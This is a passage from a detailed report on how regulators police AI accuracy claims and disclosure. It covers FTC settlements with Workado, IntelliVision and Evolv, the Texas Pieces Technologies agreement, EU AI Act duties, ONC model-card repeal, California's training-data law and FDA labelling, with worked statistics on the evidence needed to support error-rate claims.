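The FTC's final *Decision and Order* dates from 21 August 2025 and lasts 20 years. Workado may make claims about how well a product detects AI-generated content only if they are not misleading and the company has competent and reliable evidence for them. It must have that evidence each time it repeats a claim, and the evidence must be timely. That probably means retesting the detector as new chatbots appear. Each violation can cost up to $53,088.

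Workado must also keep detailed records of any test that it relies on, including:

- why it chose the method and the metrics
- the test data, their sources and how many cases belong to each class
- how its processing of the test data differed from that of the training data
- what it did to keep training data out of the test
- why the test data suit the product's expected uses
- the statistical analysis, including tables that count each kind of right and wrong answer

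A company in any field could use this list as a template for testing an accuracy claim. The order requires Workado to keep the records but not to publish them. Workado also had to email its subscribers about the settlement and must send compliance reports to the FTC. It didn't admit wrongdoing, and the order contains no fine or refund.

#### A duty to publish that disappeared

The FTC's analysis of the proposed order describes a further provision that would have required Workado to post a description of its evidence on the product's web pages within a day of making a claim about a detector. That would have given customers a form of performance disclosure. Neither the proposed *Decision and Order* (2025) nor the final order contains the provision, although both refer to it by its title, "Public Statement Regarding Competent and Reliable Evidence". The FTC's published documents don't explain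 the mismatch.

Two advocacy groups commented on the proposal. Both wanted Workado to submit its detector to independent testing, and one, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, also wanted the company to publish the detector's efficacy on its website. The FTC declined, replying that the evidence for a claim could include independent testing and that the existing terms matched the conduct in the complaint. So Workado can keep selling the detector without disclosing its accuracy, as long as the company makes no claims about how well the detector works.

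### IntelliVision: zero bias and millions of faces

IntelliVision, a company in San Jose, California, makes face recognition software for home security systems and smart home panels. It claimed that the software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market and no gender or racial bias. It also claimed that it had trained the software on millions of faces and that a photo or video couldn't fool the software.

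The FTC alleged that IntelliVision lacked adequate evidence for its claims about accuracy, bias and spoofing. According to the complaint, the training set contained images of about 100,000 people, and the company had used software to create variants of those images. Variants can help a system handle changes in lighting or angle, but they don't add new people, so they do little to help it recognize someone whose face is unlike any of the 100,000.

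"Zero bias" is a much harder claim to support than "98% accurate", because no finite test can show that two error rates are identical. Suppose IntelliVision had compared 3,000 pairs of photos of different people in each demographic group and found no false matches. That would show only that each group's rate was probably below one in 1,000, and one group's rate could still be many times another's. Any difference between groups also depends on the threshold, as it did in the UK police test.

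The final order, dated 8 January 2025, prohibits IntelliVision from misrepresenting the software's accuracy, its performance across genders, ethnicities and skin tones, or its resistance to spoofing. IntelliVision must have competent and reliable testing to support any claim on these subjects. The FTC's commissioners approved the order 5–0 after receiving no comments during the comment period.

The FTC's announcements don't mention a payment, any restriction on selling the software, or any duty to retrain it, publish error rates or describe the training data. The FTC had gone further a year earlier, when it banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. But that case was about harm to shoppers from the chain's use of the technology, not about advertising.

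### Pieces Technologies: one severe error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a company in Dallas, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' records for doctors and nurses. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000. Those two limits are equal, so a hospital would learn nothing from the second unless it knew how "critical" differs from "severe".

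#### How many summaries that would take

The evidence needed for such a claim is easy to calculate. If the true error rate is r, the chance of seeing no errors in n summaries is (1 − r)ⁿ. Testers can rule out a rate of r or higher, with 95% confidence, once that chance falls to 5%:

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - r)} \approx \frac{3}{r}$$

For a rate of 1 in 100,000, n is about 300,000, so someone would have to check 300,000 summaries against the patients' records and find no severe errors. If they found one, they would need to check about 474,000 in total. At five minutes each, checking 300,000 summaries would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of one person's full-time work.

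If reviewers notice only 80% of severe errors, the number of error-free summaries needed rises to 375,000. The company could use another AI system to check the summaries, but it would first have to measure how many severe errors that system misses. A more ordinary test, in which 1,000 summaries showed no severe errors, would support only the claim that the error rate is below 3 in 1,000, a limit 300 times the advertised rate.

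Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries by the time of the settlement. At the advertised rate, about 54 of them would contain a severe error.

#### The settlement

In September 2024, the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced that his office's investigation had found the figures "likely inaccurate". He relied on the state's consumer protection law, which, like section 5, bans deceptive conduct in trade. The legal and trade accounts of the settlement give no alternative error rate, so outsiders can't judge how far off the advertised rate was.

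Pieces denied any wrongdoing. It said that it had represented its error rate accurately and that the attorney general's press release misrepresented the agreement. The company said it had been developing a system for classifying the risk of hallucinations because the industry lacked one. But without a shared definition of "severe", a hospital couldn't check the company's error rate or compare it with a competitor's.

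According to Orrick's *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement* (2024), the five-year agreement required Pieces either to disclose clearly what any metric in its marketing meant and how it was calculated, or to retain an independent auditor. With the definition and the method, a hospital's own doctors can judge whether the test resembles their wards. An auditor may be better at catching a false figure, but if Pieces chose the audit, the hospital might never learn what "severe" means.

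Pieces must also give its customers documentation of the product's purpose, limitations, foreseeable misuses and risks of harm. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* adds that the documentation must cover the data or models used in training, and that customers must get whatever they reasonably need to monitor the output for patterns of inaccuracy. These are the most useful terms for customers in any of the four cases, because hospitals get the information whether or not Pieces advertises a figure. Pieces paid no penalty, and the law firms' summaries of the agreement mention no duty to inform patients, publish the documentation or meet a particular error rate.

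### Evolv: a claim that failed at both settings

Evolv Technologies, of Massachusetts, sells walk-through scanners meant to detect weapons. Over 800 US schools had them. According to the FTC, Evolv claimed that the scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless items, cut labour costs by 70%, and be faster and more accurate than metal detectors.

In October 2022 an Evolv scanner at a school reportedly missed a seven-inch knife, which someone then used to stab a student there. School officials raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. The scanners also flagged laptops, binders and water bottles. In 2023 Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting to detect more knives, but told customers it would still miss some, raise more false alarms and perhaps require more staff. It also advised schools to add conveyor belts so that harmless items could bypass the scanner, which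 made the system more like the cheaper metal detectors it was supposed to improve on.

Evolv had in effect advertised the best result from each end of the sensitivity scale. At one school, the scanner missed a knife at a setting that gave fewer alarms, and raising the sensitivity brought the false alarm rate to 50%. A single school's experience doesn't establish the scanner's error rates, but one missed knife disproves the claim that it detects "all weapons". To support its other claims, Evolv would have needed to report weapons found and false alarms at the same setting, and compare them with results from a metal detector tested on the same visitors.

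A federal court entered the order on 5 December 2024. According to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), the order lists ten kinds of claim that Evolv may make only with sufficient evidence, including claims about detection accuracy, false alarm rates, screening speed, labour costs and the results of any testing.

This order also let schools that had signed contracts between April 2022 and June 2023 cancel within 60 days of being notified. It excluded schools that had first run a pilot of at least 30 days, had bought 15 or more scanners, or had deployed additional scanners more than 45 days after the first. Some of the excluded schools had presumably had a chance to see the scanners at work. The FTC approved the settlement 5–0, although Commissioner Holyoak (2024), who supported the complaint, opposed the right to cancel.

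Evolv admitted no wrongdoing and paid no penalty. Schools that cancelled still owed any fees due by the cancellation date. The order didn't require Evolv to have its scanners tested independently, publish their detection rates or tell schools which setting to use. Schools that kept their contracts learned from the order that the FTC considered some of the marketing misleading, but they didn't learn how many knives the scanners would miss.

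### Why the training data matter to the claim

Workado's case shows the most practical reason to ask about training data. Testing produced the 53% figure, but a customer who knew that the model was trained only on academic abstracts could have predicted trouble with blog posts without a test.

Knowing the training data also helps a buyer judge whether the test was fair. For example, IntelliVision's accuracy figure would have been inflated if the company had put some variants of one person's image in the training set and others in the test set. Nobody outside the company could detect this from the accuracy figure alone. The FTC's list of records for Workado includes the steps taken to avoid such overlap. Crowell's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) notes that the standards of evidence for AI performance claims are still developing, but expects them to involve information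 about both testing and training.

A description of the training data can't replace a test, though. A model trained on millions of faces can still perform badly, and one trained on a narrow set sometimes does well on faces outside that set. "Trained on millions of faces" is also a selling point, and it can be false even if the accuracy figure beside it is true.

#### Datasheets and model cards

Developers who want to describe their data have had a standard format since 2018, when Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed *Datasheets for Datasets*. They took the idea from the electronics industry, where a datasheet comes with every component. The creators of a dataset answer questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and labelled it, what it is suitable for and who maintains it.

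Margaret Mitchell and colleagues followed with *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). A model card is a short document that describes a trained model's intended uses, its training and test data, and the metrics and any thresholds used, with results broken down by relevant groups and conditions. A reader could use a properly completed card to answer nearly every question about a claim of "98% accurate".

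Many model cards are incomplete. In *What's documented in AI?* (2024), Liang, Rajani and colleagues analysed 32,111 of them on Hugging Face. Developers filled in the section on training most consistently and were least likely to fill in the sections on evaluation, limitations and environmental impact. Someone choosing a model there can often find out how the developers trained it but not how well it works.

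Popular datasets tend to have more complete documentation. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) found that 86% of the 100 most downloaded datasets on Hugging Face had cards with every recommended section filled in, compared with 7.9% of datasets with no downloads. This may be because popular datasets are documented more carefully or because good documentation attracts users. A filled-in section isn't necessarily accurate or detailed, so these percentages are best read as upper limits on the share of good cards.

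Both studies cover a site where developers share their work openly. Companies that sell closed models also publish model cards, but the review of nine leading model families described earlier found no calibration figures in any. The formats are voluntary, so a developer can leave out an embarrassing result. But if a company uses a card to attract customers, the FTC could presumably ask for evidence for the claims in it, as with any other advertisement.

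### The FTC's 2026 proposal on "accuracy"

On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on what it calls the suppression of accuracy in AI systems. A December 2025 executive order had directed the agency to address state laws that require changes to AI models' "truthful outputs". The commission voted 2–0 to seek comments and accepted them until 31 July (FTC, 2026).

The FTC's proposal argues that AI companies have told customers, explicitly or by implication, that their systems aim to give the best answer that technology and resources allow. A company that secretly steers answers towards another goal, such as an ideological one, may therefore be deceiving them. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that this would apply even if the company were trying to comply with a state law. The FTC names Colorado's Artificial Intelligence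 Act as an example and suggests that federal law overrides such laws where the two conflict.

A company could avoid liability by disclosing its aims. The FTC's summary, reprinted in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), says the disclosure would have to make clear that the company puts other objectives ahead of those that customers requested or would expect. A sentence buried in the terms of service wouldn't be enough.

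The proposal treats deliberate steering differently from hallucinations caused by technological limits. Under this theory, a chatbot that invented a third of its answers would generally raise no concern as long as its developer was trying to make it accurate. Despite its title, the proposal has little to do with how often a system is right. The usual rule would still apply if the developer advertised an accuracy figure.

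#### Objections

In a comment published by the think tank TechFreedom, Sayyed supports parts of the proposal, including its treatment of fine print and its reaffirmation of the substantiation rule. But he argues that the FTC never defines accuracy. A request for marriage advice, unlike a factual question, has many defensible answers, so nobody can measure how far a reply departs from the best one. He would limit the theory to what can be verified, such as whether a system consulted the sources it was told to use.

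He also faults the FTC's evidence. The agency infers what customers expect partly from slogans that he regards as puffery, and partly from a report that users accept over 90% of AI answers without checking them. That report may show that people rely on chatbots, but not what they believe about how companies train them. He writes that the FTC's only source for its claim that companies train models to distort facts is a news story about one employee's remarks. He thinks the FTC should meet a standard similar to the reasonable basis it demands from advertisers.

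His other main objection is that the proposal is selective. Its examples of steering concern equity and left-wing ideology, but it exempts limits imposed for cybersecurity. An undisclosed refusal also keeps users from getting what they asked for. The exemption may be good policy, but it doesn't follow from a rule against hidden objectives.

Others want the FTC to drop the proposal. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, object on behalf of a digital rights group that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the National Consumer Law Center disputes the premise that correcting a system's biases makes it less accurate. That premise is doubtful in general. A face matcher that returns fewer false matches for Black women, with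 no more errors for anyone else, is both less biased and more accurate. In other cases, equalising error rates does reduce overall accuracy, and only a test can show which is happening.

At the end of August 2026, the Federal Register still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal with no effective date. Even a final version would be non-binding. It would explain how the FTC interprets existing law, but would not require developers to measure or publish error rates.

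## What current law requires developers to declare

A few laws, unlike the FTC's rule on evidence for advertising claims, require disclosure even from companies that advertise no accuracy figure. They cover high-risk systems and general-purpose models in the European Union, health-record software and medical devices in US hospitals, and generative AI offered to Californians. Nearly all of the required disclosures are about performance or training data. None of these laws gives users a general right to a calibrated probability with each output, though the European rules for high-risk systems come closest.

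### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) reserves most of its disclosure duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, scoring people for credit and identifying people by their faces. AI in products that already fall under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices and toys, can also be high-risk. Neither annex is likely to cover a mushroom app for hobbyists.

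The provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must give the information to deployers. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, defines a deployer as any person or organisation that uses a system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. A bank that buys credit-scoring software would therefore receive the instructions for use, but a customer whose loan it refuses would not.

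#### What the instructions must contain

Article 13 lists the contents of those instructions. In the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, they include:

- the system's intended purpose
- the level of accuracy that the provider tested and that deployers can expect, with the metrics
- known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect that accuracy
- when appropriate, the system's performance for the specific groups of people it is meant for
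- when appropriate, specifications for the input data, or other relevant information about the training, validation and test data
- where applicable, information that helps deployers interpret the output and use it appropriately

The accuracy items impose a real duty to disclose performance, which Article 15 repeats. The duty to provide information about training data is much weaker. It applies only "when appropriate", and the word "or" seems to let a provider specify the input data instead. For example, the maker of a face-matching system might state the minimum number of pixels between the eyes without saying whose faces it used for training.

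The requirement to report results for separate groups also applies only "when appropriate". A provider whose software had error rates like those in the UK police test would find it hard to argue that deployers didn't need the group results. But the provider first decides whether reporting them is appropriate, and a deployer who never sees them has little reason to challenge that decision.

#### An accuracy duty without a number

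Article 15 also requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy". The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page sets no numerical level for any kind of system. It requires the Commission to work with measurement authorities and others to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

Article 9 of the Act requires providers to test their systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined in advance. These thresholds are pass marks for the system as a whole, not probabilities for individual outputs, and they need only suit the system's intended purpose. The provider chooses the metric, the test data and the result that the system must reach before it goes on sale.

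The choice of metric matters as much in these declarations as in an advertisement. If the essay detector described earlier were classed as high-risk, its provider could declare the 98% figure and omit that only 52% of its flags were right. A school would then have to argue that it needed the 52% figure to interpret a flag.

Article 13 covers unrepresentative test data better. Suppose a company sells software that screens job applications, and has tested it on 200 applicants to one Dutch bank, all of whom experienced recruiters considered suitable. The software may do worse on applications in Spanish for nursing jobs. That is a foreseeable circumstance affecting accuracy, so the instructions should mention it.

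Suppose the company decided in advance that the software must pass at least 90% of suitable applicants, and it passed 186 of the 200, or 93%. The 95% Wilson interval runs from about 89% to 96%, so the true rate could be below 90%. If the software had passed 930 out of 1,000, the interval would be about 91% to 94%, and the company could be fairly confident that the software met its standard.

The Act doesn't specify whether the observed rate or the lower end of the interval must reach the acceptance level, and it doesn't expressly require the instructions to give the number of test cases. A careful provider would use the lower end and publish the number, since a deployer can't otherwise tell whether a rate of 93% is reliable or due to chance. For most of the uses in Annex III, the provider assesses its own compliance, so no outside body reviews these choices before the product goes on sale.

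#### Whether each output needs a calibrated score

Neither article mentions calibration, probability or confidence in an individual output. The argument that the Act still requires providers to disclose confidence rests on the first paragraph of Article 13, which requires systems to be transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Suppose credit-scoring software gives a bank's loan applicant a 7% risk of default, but 15% of applicants with that score go on to default. The bank can't interpret the score correctly without knowing about this error, and if it takes the number literally, it will lend to people it meant to refuse.

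The provider could fix this by calibrating the score or by stating in the instructions that the number only ranks applicants and isn't a probability. Either would let the bank interpret the output. A provider whose software prints only "approve" or "refer to a human" would have no score to explain, and nothing in Article 13 clearly obliges it to add one.

The remaining provisions do not require confidence scores either. The instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information that explains its output, but only "where applicable", so a provider whose system lacks that ability has nothing to describe. The instructions must also describe the technical measures that help people interpret outputs when overseeing the system. A calibrated score would be a good measure of that kind, but the provider can choose another.

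The most defensible reading is that providers must explain any percentage they display but don't have to display one. Deployers who want more, such as calibration test results, can ask for it in the contract. No court has had to settle the point, because the obligations don't apply yet.

#### The postponement

The original Act would have applied these rules to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2027. In July 2026 the EU delayed them by adopting an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The new dates, shown on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* page, are 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. Companies that sell screening software to employers therefore have 16 more months to comply, and makers of AI-based medical devices have another year.

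The amending regulation also adds a paragraph to Article 2 that lets the Commission limit specific requirements in Articles 9 to 15 where certain EU product laws already give equivalent or better protection. The Commission must specify which systems and requirements are affected by 2 August 2027. Until then, makers of products covered by those laws can't be sure how much of Articles 13 and 15 will apply to them. The limits must not reduce the overall level of protection, so they should mostly remove duplication.

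### The public summary of training data for general-purpose models

A different part of the Act covers general-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots. Under Article 53, providers of these models, including open-source ones, must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training, following a template from the Commission's AI Office. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

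In the template, the provider must list the main public datasets and state whether it licensed private ones and whether it used data from its own customers or text generated by other models. For material collected from the web, the provider must name the largest sources, which for a big company are the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content taken. It must also describe how it respected copyright holders' opt-outs and removed illegal content.

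The summary mainly helps people find out whether a provider used their work or data. It is much less useful for judging a model's accuracy. Providers report the amount of text in broad ranges, and the middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, a ten-thousandfold difference. A forager could learn that a model's makers had collected text from a mycology website, but not how many descriptions of the fool's funnel that text contained or whether they were right.

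Article 53 also requires technical documentation, including evaluation results, which providers must give to the AI Office and national authorities on request. Companies that build products on the model receive a separate set of documents. The public gets only the training summary and whatever performance figures the provider chooses to publish.

### The rule for US health-record software, and its repeal

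The most detailed federal disclosure rule for AI in the United States expires on 28 December 2026. It came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the part of the US health department that certifies software for electronic patient records. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals and doctors need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. By 2021, 96% of hospitals and 78% of physicians had certified software, so ONC could reach almost every hospital by adding a condition to the certificate.

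#### The 31 source attributes

ONC finalised the rule in December 2023. It covered "predictive decision support interventions". Crowell & Moring's *Taking a Closer Look at ONC's AI Transparency Regulations* (2024), quoting the rule, defines these as technologies that support decisions with models that derive relationships from training data and produce a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. Examples include sepsis alerts and scores for a patient's risk of returning to hospital.

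From January 2025, certified software that offered such a tool had to give users access to 31 "source attributes", which ONC also called a model card. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on a site about AI in healthcare, these included who built and funded the tool, its intended use and patients, its known risks, its training data, how it was validated, how well it performed, and how the developer would maintain and monitor it.

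Healthcare Dive reported in 2023 that developers had to make the information available to a limited set of identified users, not to the public. They also had to let those users revise the attributes and give feedback on the tool, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). Developers had to manage the tool's risks and publicly disclose how they did so.

The attributes described a tool as a whole, including its performance and training data. A doctor who saw a sepsis alert could look up how the model had performed in validation, but the rule didn't entitle the doctor to a calibrated probability that this particular patient had sepsis.

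#### ONC's reasons for removing them

In January 2025 President Trump revoked an executive order on safe and trustworthy AI that ONC had cited in support of the rule. A new order required agencies to review what they had done under the old one. In December 2025 ONC proposed to drop the attributes and the risk-management duties, giving four reasons besides the executive orders (Federal Register, 2025).

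ONC's first argument was that clinicians didn't use the attributes. Software developers had told the agency that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to read them while caring for patients. After almost a year, ONC knew of no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened one.

It also said that the expected benefits hadn't appeared, and that it had found no research showing that the attributes had improved hospitals' evaluation or use of AI. In the original rule, ONC had predicted that better-informed hospitals would choose more accurate models, which could save up to $3 billion over ten years for sepsis alone.

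The other two reasons were fairness and innovation. The rule applied to developers of certified record software but not to the many other companies selling similar AI to hospitals, and ONC lacked the authority to cover them all. Developers had also complained that the rule was burdensome and held back new products.

#### The objections

The American Hospital Association (2026), which represents nearly 5,000 hospitals and other health organisations, asked ONC to keep the attributes. Hospitals had told the association that this was one of the few standards giving them information about AI when they chose and installed it. Hospitals buy the software, so their view on this point deserves more weight than that of the companies selling it.

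The association's comment also shows a gap in ONC's first argument. Evidence that few clinicians open the attributes does little to show whether buyers need them. A nurse responding to an alert at 3 a.m. has little use for a description of the training population, but the committee deciding whether to buy the tool can use one.

California's attorney general made a longer case in a letter (California Department of Justice, 2026). The office has been investigating healthcare algorithms since August 2022. Many of the hospitals it questioned had relied on the vendor's own assessment that a tool was ethical and unbiased. The hospitals generally knew little about how vendors had built their models, and some said vendors withheld important information as proprietary. The attorney general argued that ONC should improve the cards if hospitals found them hard to use.

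The letter's best example is an algorithm that hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care. A 2019 study in *Science* found that it was far less likely to select Black patients than White patients with similar needs. The algorithm used healthcare costs as a stand-in for medical need, and Black patients tended to cost less because they had less access to care. It could have predicted costs very accurately and still chosen the wrong people. A performance figure would not have revealed the flaw, but a description of what the algorithm predicted might have prompted someone to ask about it.

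The letter also mentions a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, in which about 90% of more than 150 responses rated transparency as important. That shows demand among organisations that had already joined a group devoted to the subject, but not that a model card led anyone to a better decision. ONC was right that such evidence was missing, but its proposal appeared within a year of the attributes' first use, which left researchers little time to collect and publish results on purchasing decisions. The proposal also cites no usage records or survey of hospitals, only developers' reports and the absence of published evidence.

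Another critique, *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), pointed out that the rule had been the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified records. It also raised concerns about timing, since two-thirds of clinicians were already using AI at work.

#### The final rule

ONC released the final rule on 26 October 2026. It had proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria, but *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that it removed 14 and revised seven. ONC kept its privacy and security requirements after objections but removed the source attributes.

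According to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026), developers no longer have to display the attributes, keep them up to date or meet the certification requirements on managing a predictive tool's risks. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of the public comments on this part of the proposal opposed the removal, and some made the point about purchasing committees. ONC acknowledged that transparency had value but replied that clinicians rarely opened the cards, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration and the federal rule against discrimination in healthcare.

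ONC estimates that the whole rule will save $1.55 billion, the present value of about $108 million a year in perpetuity at a 7% discount rate. That total covers every criterion removed or revised, so dropping the model cards alone must save less. ONC's earlier forecast for sepsis was up to $3 billion over ten years. Both figures are estimates, and hospitals will now have fewer ways to find out whether the sepsis forecast could have come true.

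In the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC also predicts that lower barriers to certification will bring in more competitors and give hospitals more choice, a benefit that is harder to price. The EHR Association (2026), which represents record-software developers, welcomed several of the changes while it was still evaluating the rule.

The rule appeared in the Federal Register on 28 October. Its changes to the attributes take effect on 28 December 2026, the general effective date given in GAO's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*. After that, a hospital that wants the information will have to negotiate for it. Nonalgorithmic advises writing the 31 attributes into the purchase agreement and requiring them again with every update to the model. A large hospital chain can probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital may have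 to accept the vendor's standard terms. Customers of Pieces Technologies are better placed than most, because the Texas settlement requires the company to document its product for them.

### California's training-data law

California's Assembly Bill 2013, signed in September 2024, requires developers of generative AI to describe their training data on their websites. Since 1 January 2026, it has applied to systems that the public in California can use, paid or free, if the developer released or substantially modified them on or after 1 January 2022. Generative AI means systems that produce content such as text, images or video, so the law covers chatbots but probably not a classifier that only attaches a species name to a photo.

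The developer must post a high-level summary of the datasets, including:

- their sources or owners
- how they serve the system's intended purpose
- the number of data points, which the developer may give as a general range
- the types of data points
- whether copyright, trademark or patent protects any of the data
- whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
- whether they contain personal information or aggregate consumer information
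- how the developer cleaned or modified the data, and why
- when the data were collected, and whether collection continues
- when the developer first used the datasets
- whether the developer used synthetic data

The law exempts systems whose sole purpose is security and integrity or the operation of aircraft, and systems developed for national security and available only to a federal body. It doesn't require developers to publish accuracy figures or show a confidence score.

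A few items would help someone judge where a system may fail. The dates show which events it can't have learned about, and the types of data may reveal that it learned mostly from one kind of text. But the law doesn't define how detailed a high-level summary must be, so a developer could describe a source only as "publicly available web pages", which gives readers almost no information.

#### xAI's lawsuit

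xAI, the company that makes the chatbot Grok, sued California's attorney general in federal court in December 2025 to stop the state from enforcing the law. It argued that its choice of datasets is a trade secret, and that forcing it to publish details would destroy the secret's value, so that the state would be taking its property without compensation. It also argued that the law compels it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, and that the requirements are too vague to follow.

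The first and third arguments are somewhat in tension. If the law requires only a general summary, a developer may be able to comply without revealing anything a competitor could use. The term "high-level" is misleading if the law requires enough detail to expose a trade secret. Both arguments could still succeed if a developer can't tell in advance which reading the state will enforce.

In March 2026 the district court denied xAI a preliminary injunction, which left the duty to publish in force while the case continued. The court did not make a final decision on whether the law is constitutional, so xAI could still win. A final ruling could also affect other states, because nearly any law that demands details of training data from a private company will face the same objections about secrecy and compelled speech.

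### Labels on medical devices in the United States

ONC's argument that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees the safety of algorithms holds only for software that legally counts as a medical device. Congress has excluded some decision-support software for health professionals from that category. To qualify for the exclusion, the software must, among other things, let them independently review the basis for its recommendations. Nonalgorithmic notes that many tools inside patient records fall outside the FDA's device review.

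Software that counts as a device is subject to the same general labelling regulations as a scalpel. These require information such as directions for use, but they contain no general duty to state an AI model's accuracy or describe its training data. Some types of device, including software that marks suspicious areas on medical images, must also meet binding conditions called special controls. The labelling for this software must include a detailed summary of performance testing, with the test methods, the dataset's characteristics, the results, and an analysis by factors such as disease stage and imaging equipment.

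That is stricter than Article 13 of the EU's Act in one respect, because the label must describe the test data and break down the results whether or not the company thinks this is appropriate. But the description covers the data used for testing, so a hospital might learn that the company tested its software on scans from four makes of machine without learning that it trained the software on scans from only one.

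In January 2025, the FDA issued draft guidance called *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. It recommends that labelling state that the device uses AI and describe its inputs and outputs, the model's performance, the data the company used to develop and test the model, and its known limitations. The guidance includes an example model card for presenting this information.

These are recommendations, and FDA guidance, draft or final, doesn't bind companies. A company may use another approach if it satisfies the law. The guidance can still influence companies in practice, since FDA reviewers can ask for information before they allow a product onto the market. But if a company's label omits a description of the training data, a hospital can't cite the guidance to demand one.

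The Regulatory Review reports that randomised trials supported fewer than 2% of the AI devices the FDA had cleared. For the rest, even a good label may show only how often the software was right on a set of scans, not whether patients did better when doctors used it.

### The rules compared

"Performance" and "training data" in the table refer to what the named recipients get, and leave out documents that go only to regulators.

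| Rule | Recipients | Probability for each output | Performance | Training data | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 15 | Deployers of high-risk systems | No express duty, but any displayed score probably needs explaining | Yes, with metrics that the provider chooses | Only when appropriate | From 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| EU AI Act, Article 53 summary | The public | No | No | Yes, in summary | New models since August 2025, older ones by August 2027 |
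| ONC's source attributes | Selected users of certified record software | No | Yes | Yes | January 2025 to 28 December 2026 |
| California AB 2013 | The public | No | No | Yes, in summary | Since 1 January 2026 |
| FDA special controls for image-marking software | Users of the device | No | Yes, with results broken down | Test data only | In force |
| FDA draft guidance of January 2025 | Users of the device | No binding duty | Recommended | Recommended | Not binding |

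## Proposals to make probability disclosure compulsory, and the objections

Researchers and lawyers have proposed going further than these laws, though they disagree about what developers should have to disclose. Some want a measure of uncertainty with each output. Others want a label on the product, a model that people can follow step by step, or proof of the seller's claims.

### What the proposals ask for

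Researchers working on transparent algorithms have mostly tried to explain why a model gave an answer. In *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency*, Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues (2021) argue that people also need to know how uncertain the answer is. They separate uncertainty that comes from noisy data from uncertainty that comes from gaps in what the model has learned. A mushroom app that reported the two separately could advise a forager to retake a blurred photo, or to ask an expert about a species missing from the app's training data. They encourage developers to measure and communicate uncertainty but don't ask legislators to require it.

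Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova argue that developers of general-purpose models should be required to estimate uncertainty and pass the estimates on to users, and that this could help them comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers would put calibration plots in the technical documentation under Article 11, log the confidence of each prediction under Article 12, and use confidence to meet the transparency duty in Article 13. Ideally, they say, a model would have 100% confidence in its right answers and 0% in its wrong ones. This is a far stricter demand than calibration, since such a model would never need to show a wrong answer.

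*"Nutrition Facts Labels" for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning-Based Medical Devices* (Gerke, 2023) proposes a one-page label for medical AI that looks like the nutrition panel on food. Its 11 headings include the device's intended use, performance, data sets, limitations and alternatives. None of the headings covers confidence in an individual output. The label would list results from every test site and, where possible, describe the training data and their diversity. For devices that keep learning, the manufacturer would have to keep updating the label. Gerke also warns that a label shouldn't be used to excuse a bad product, and argues that the FDA should generally refuse to authorise a device that the manufacturer hasn't trained on diverse data, instead of settling for disclosure.

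Garrett and Rudin (2024), in *The Right to a Glass Box*, want a statute that makes interpretable AI mandatory for most uses in criminal investigations. AI is interpretable, in their sense, if people can trace each step of a decision. The statute would also require validation on adequate data. One of their examples is a New Mexico checklist that scores the risk that a defendant will commit a new offence. It adds three points for a pending charge, two for being 22 or younger, and so on, up to 13. A defence lawyer can see each point and dispute it. But eight points isn't a probability until someone measures what share of people with eight points went on to offend, so a right to interpretable AI wouldn't remove the need for calibration.

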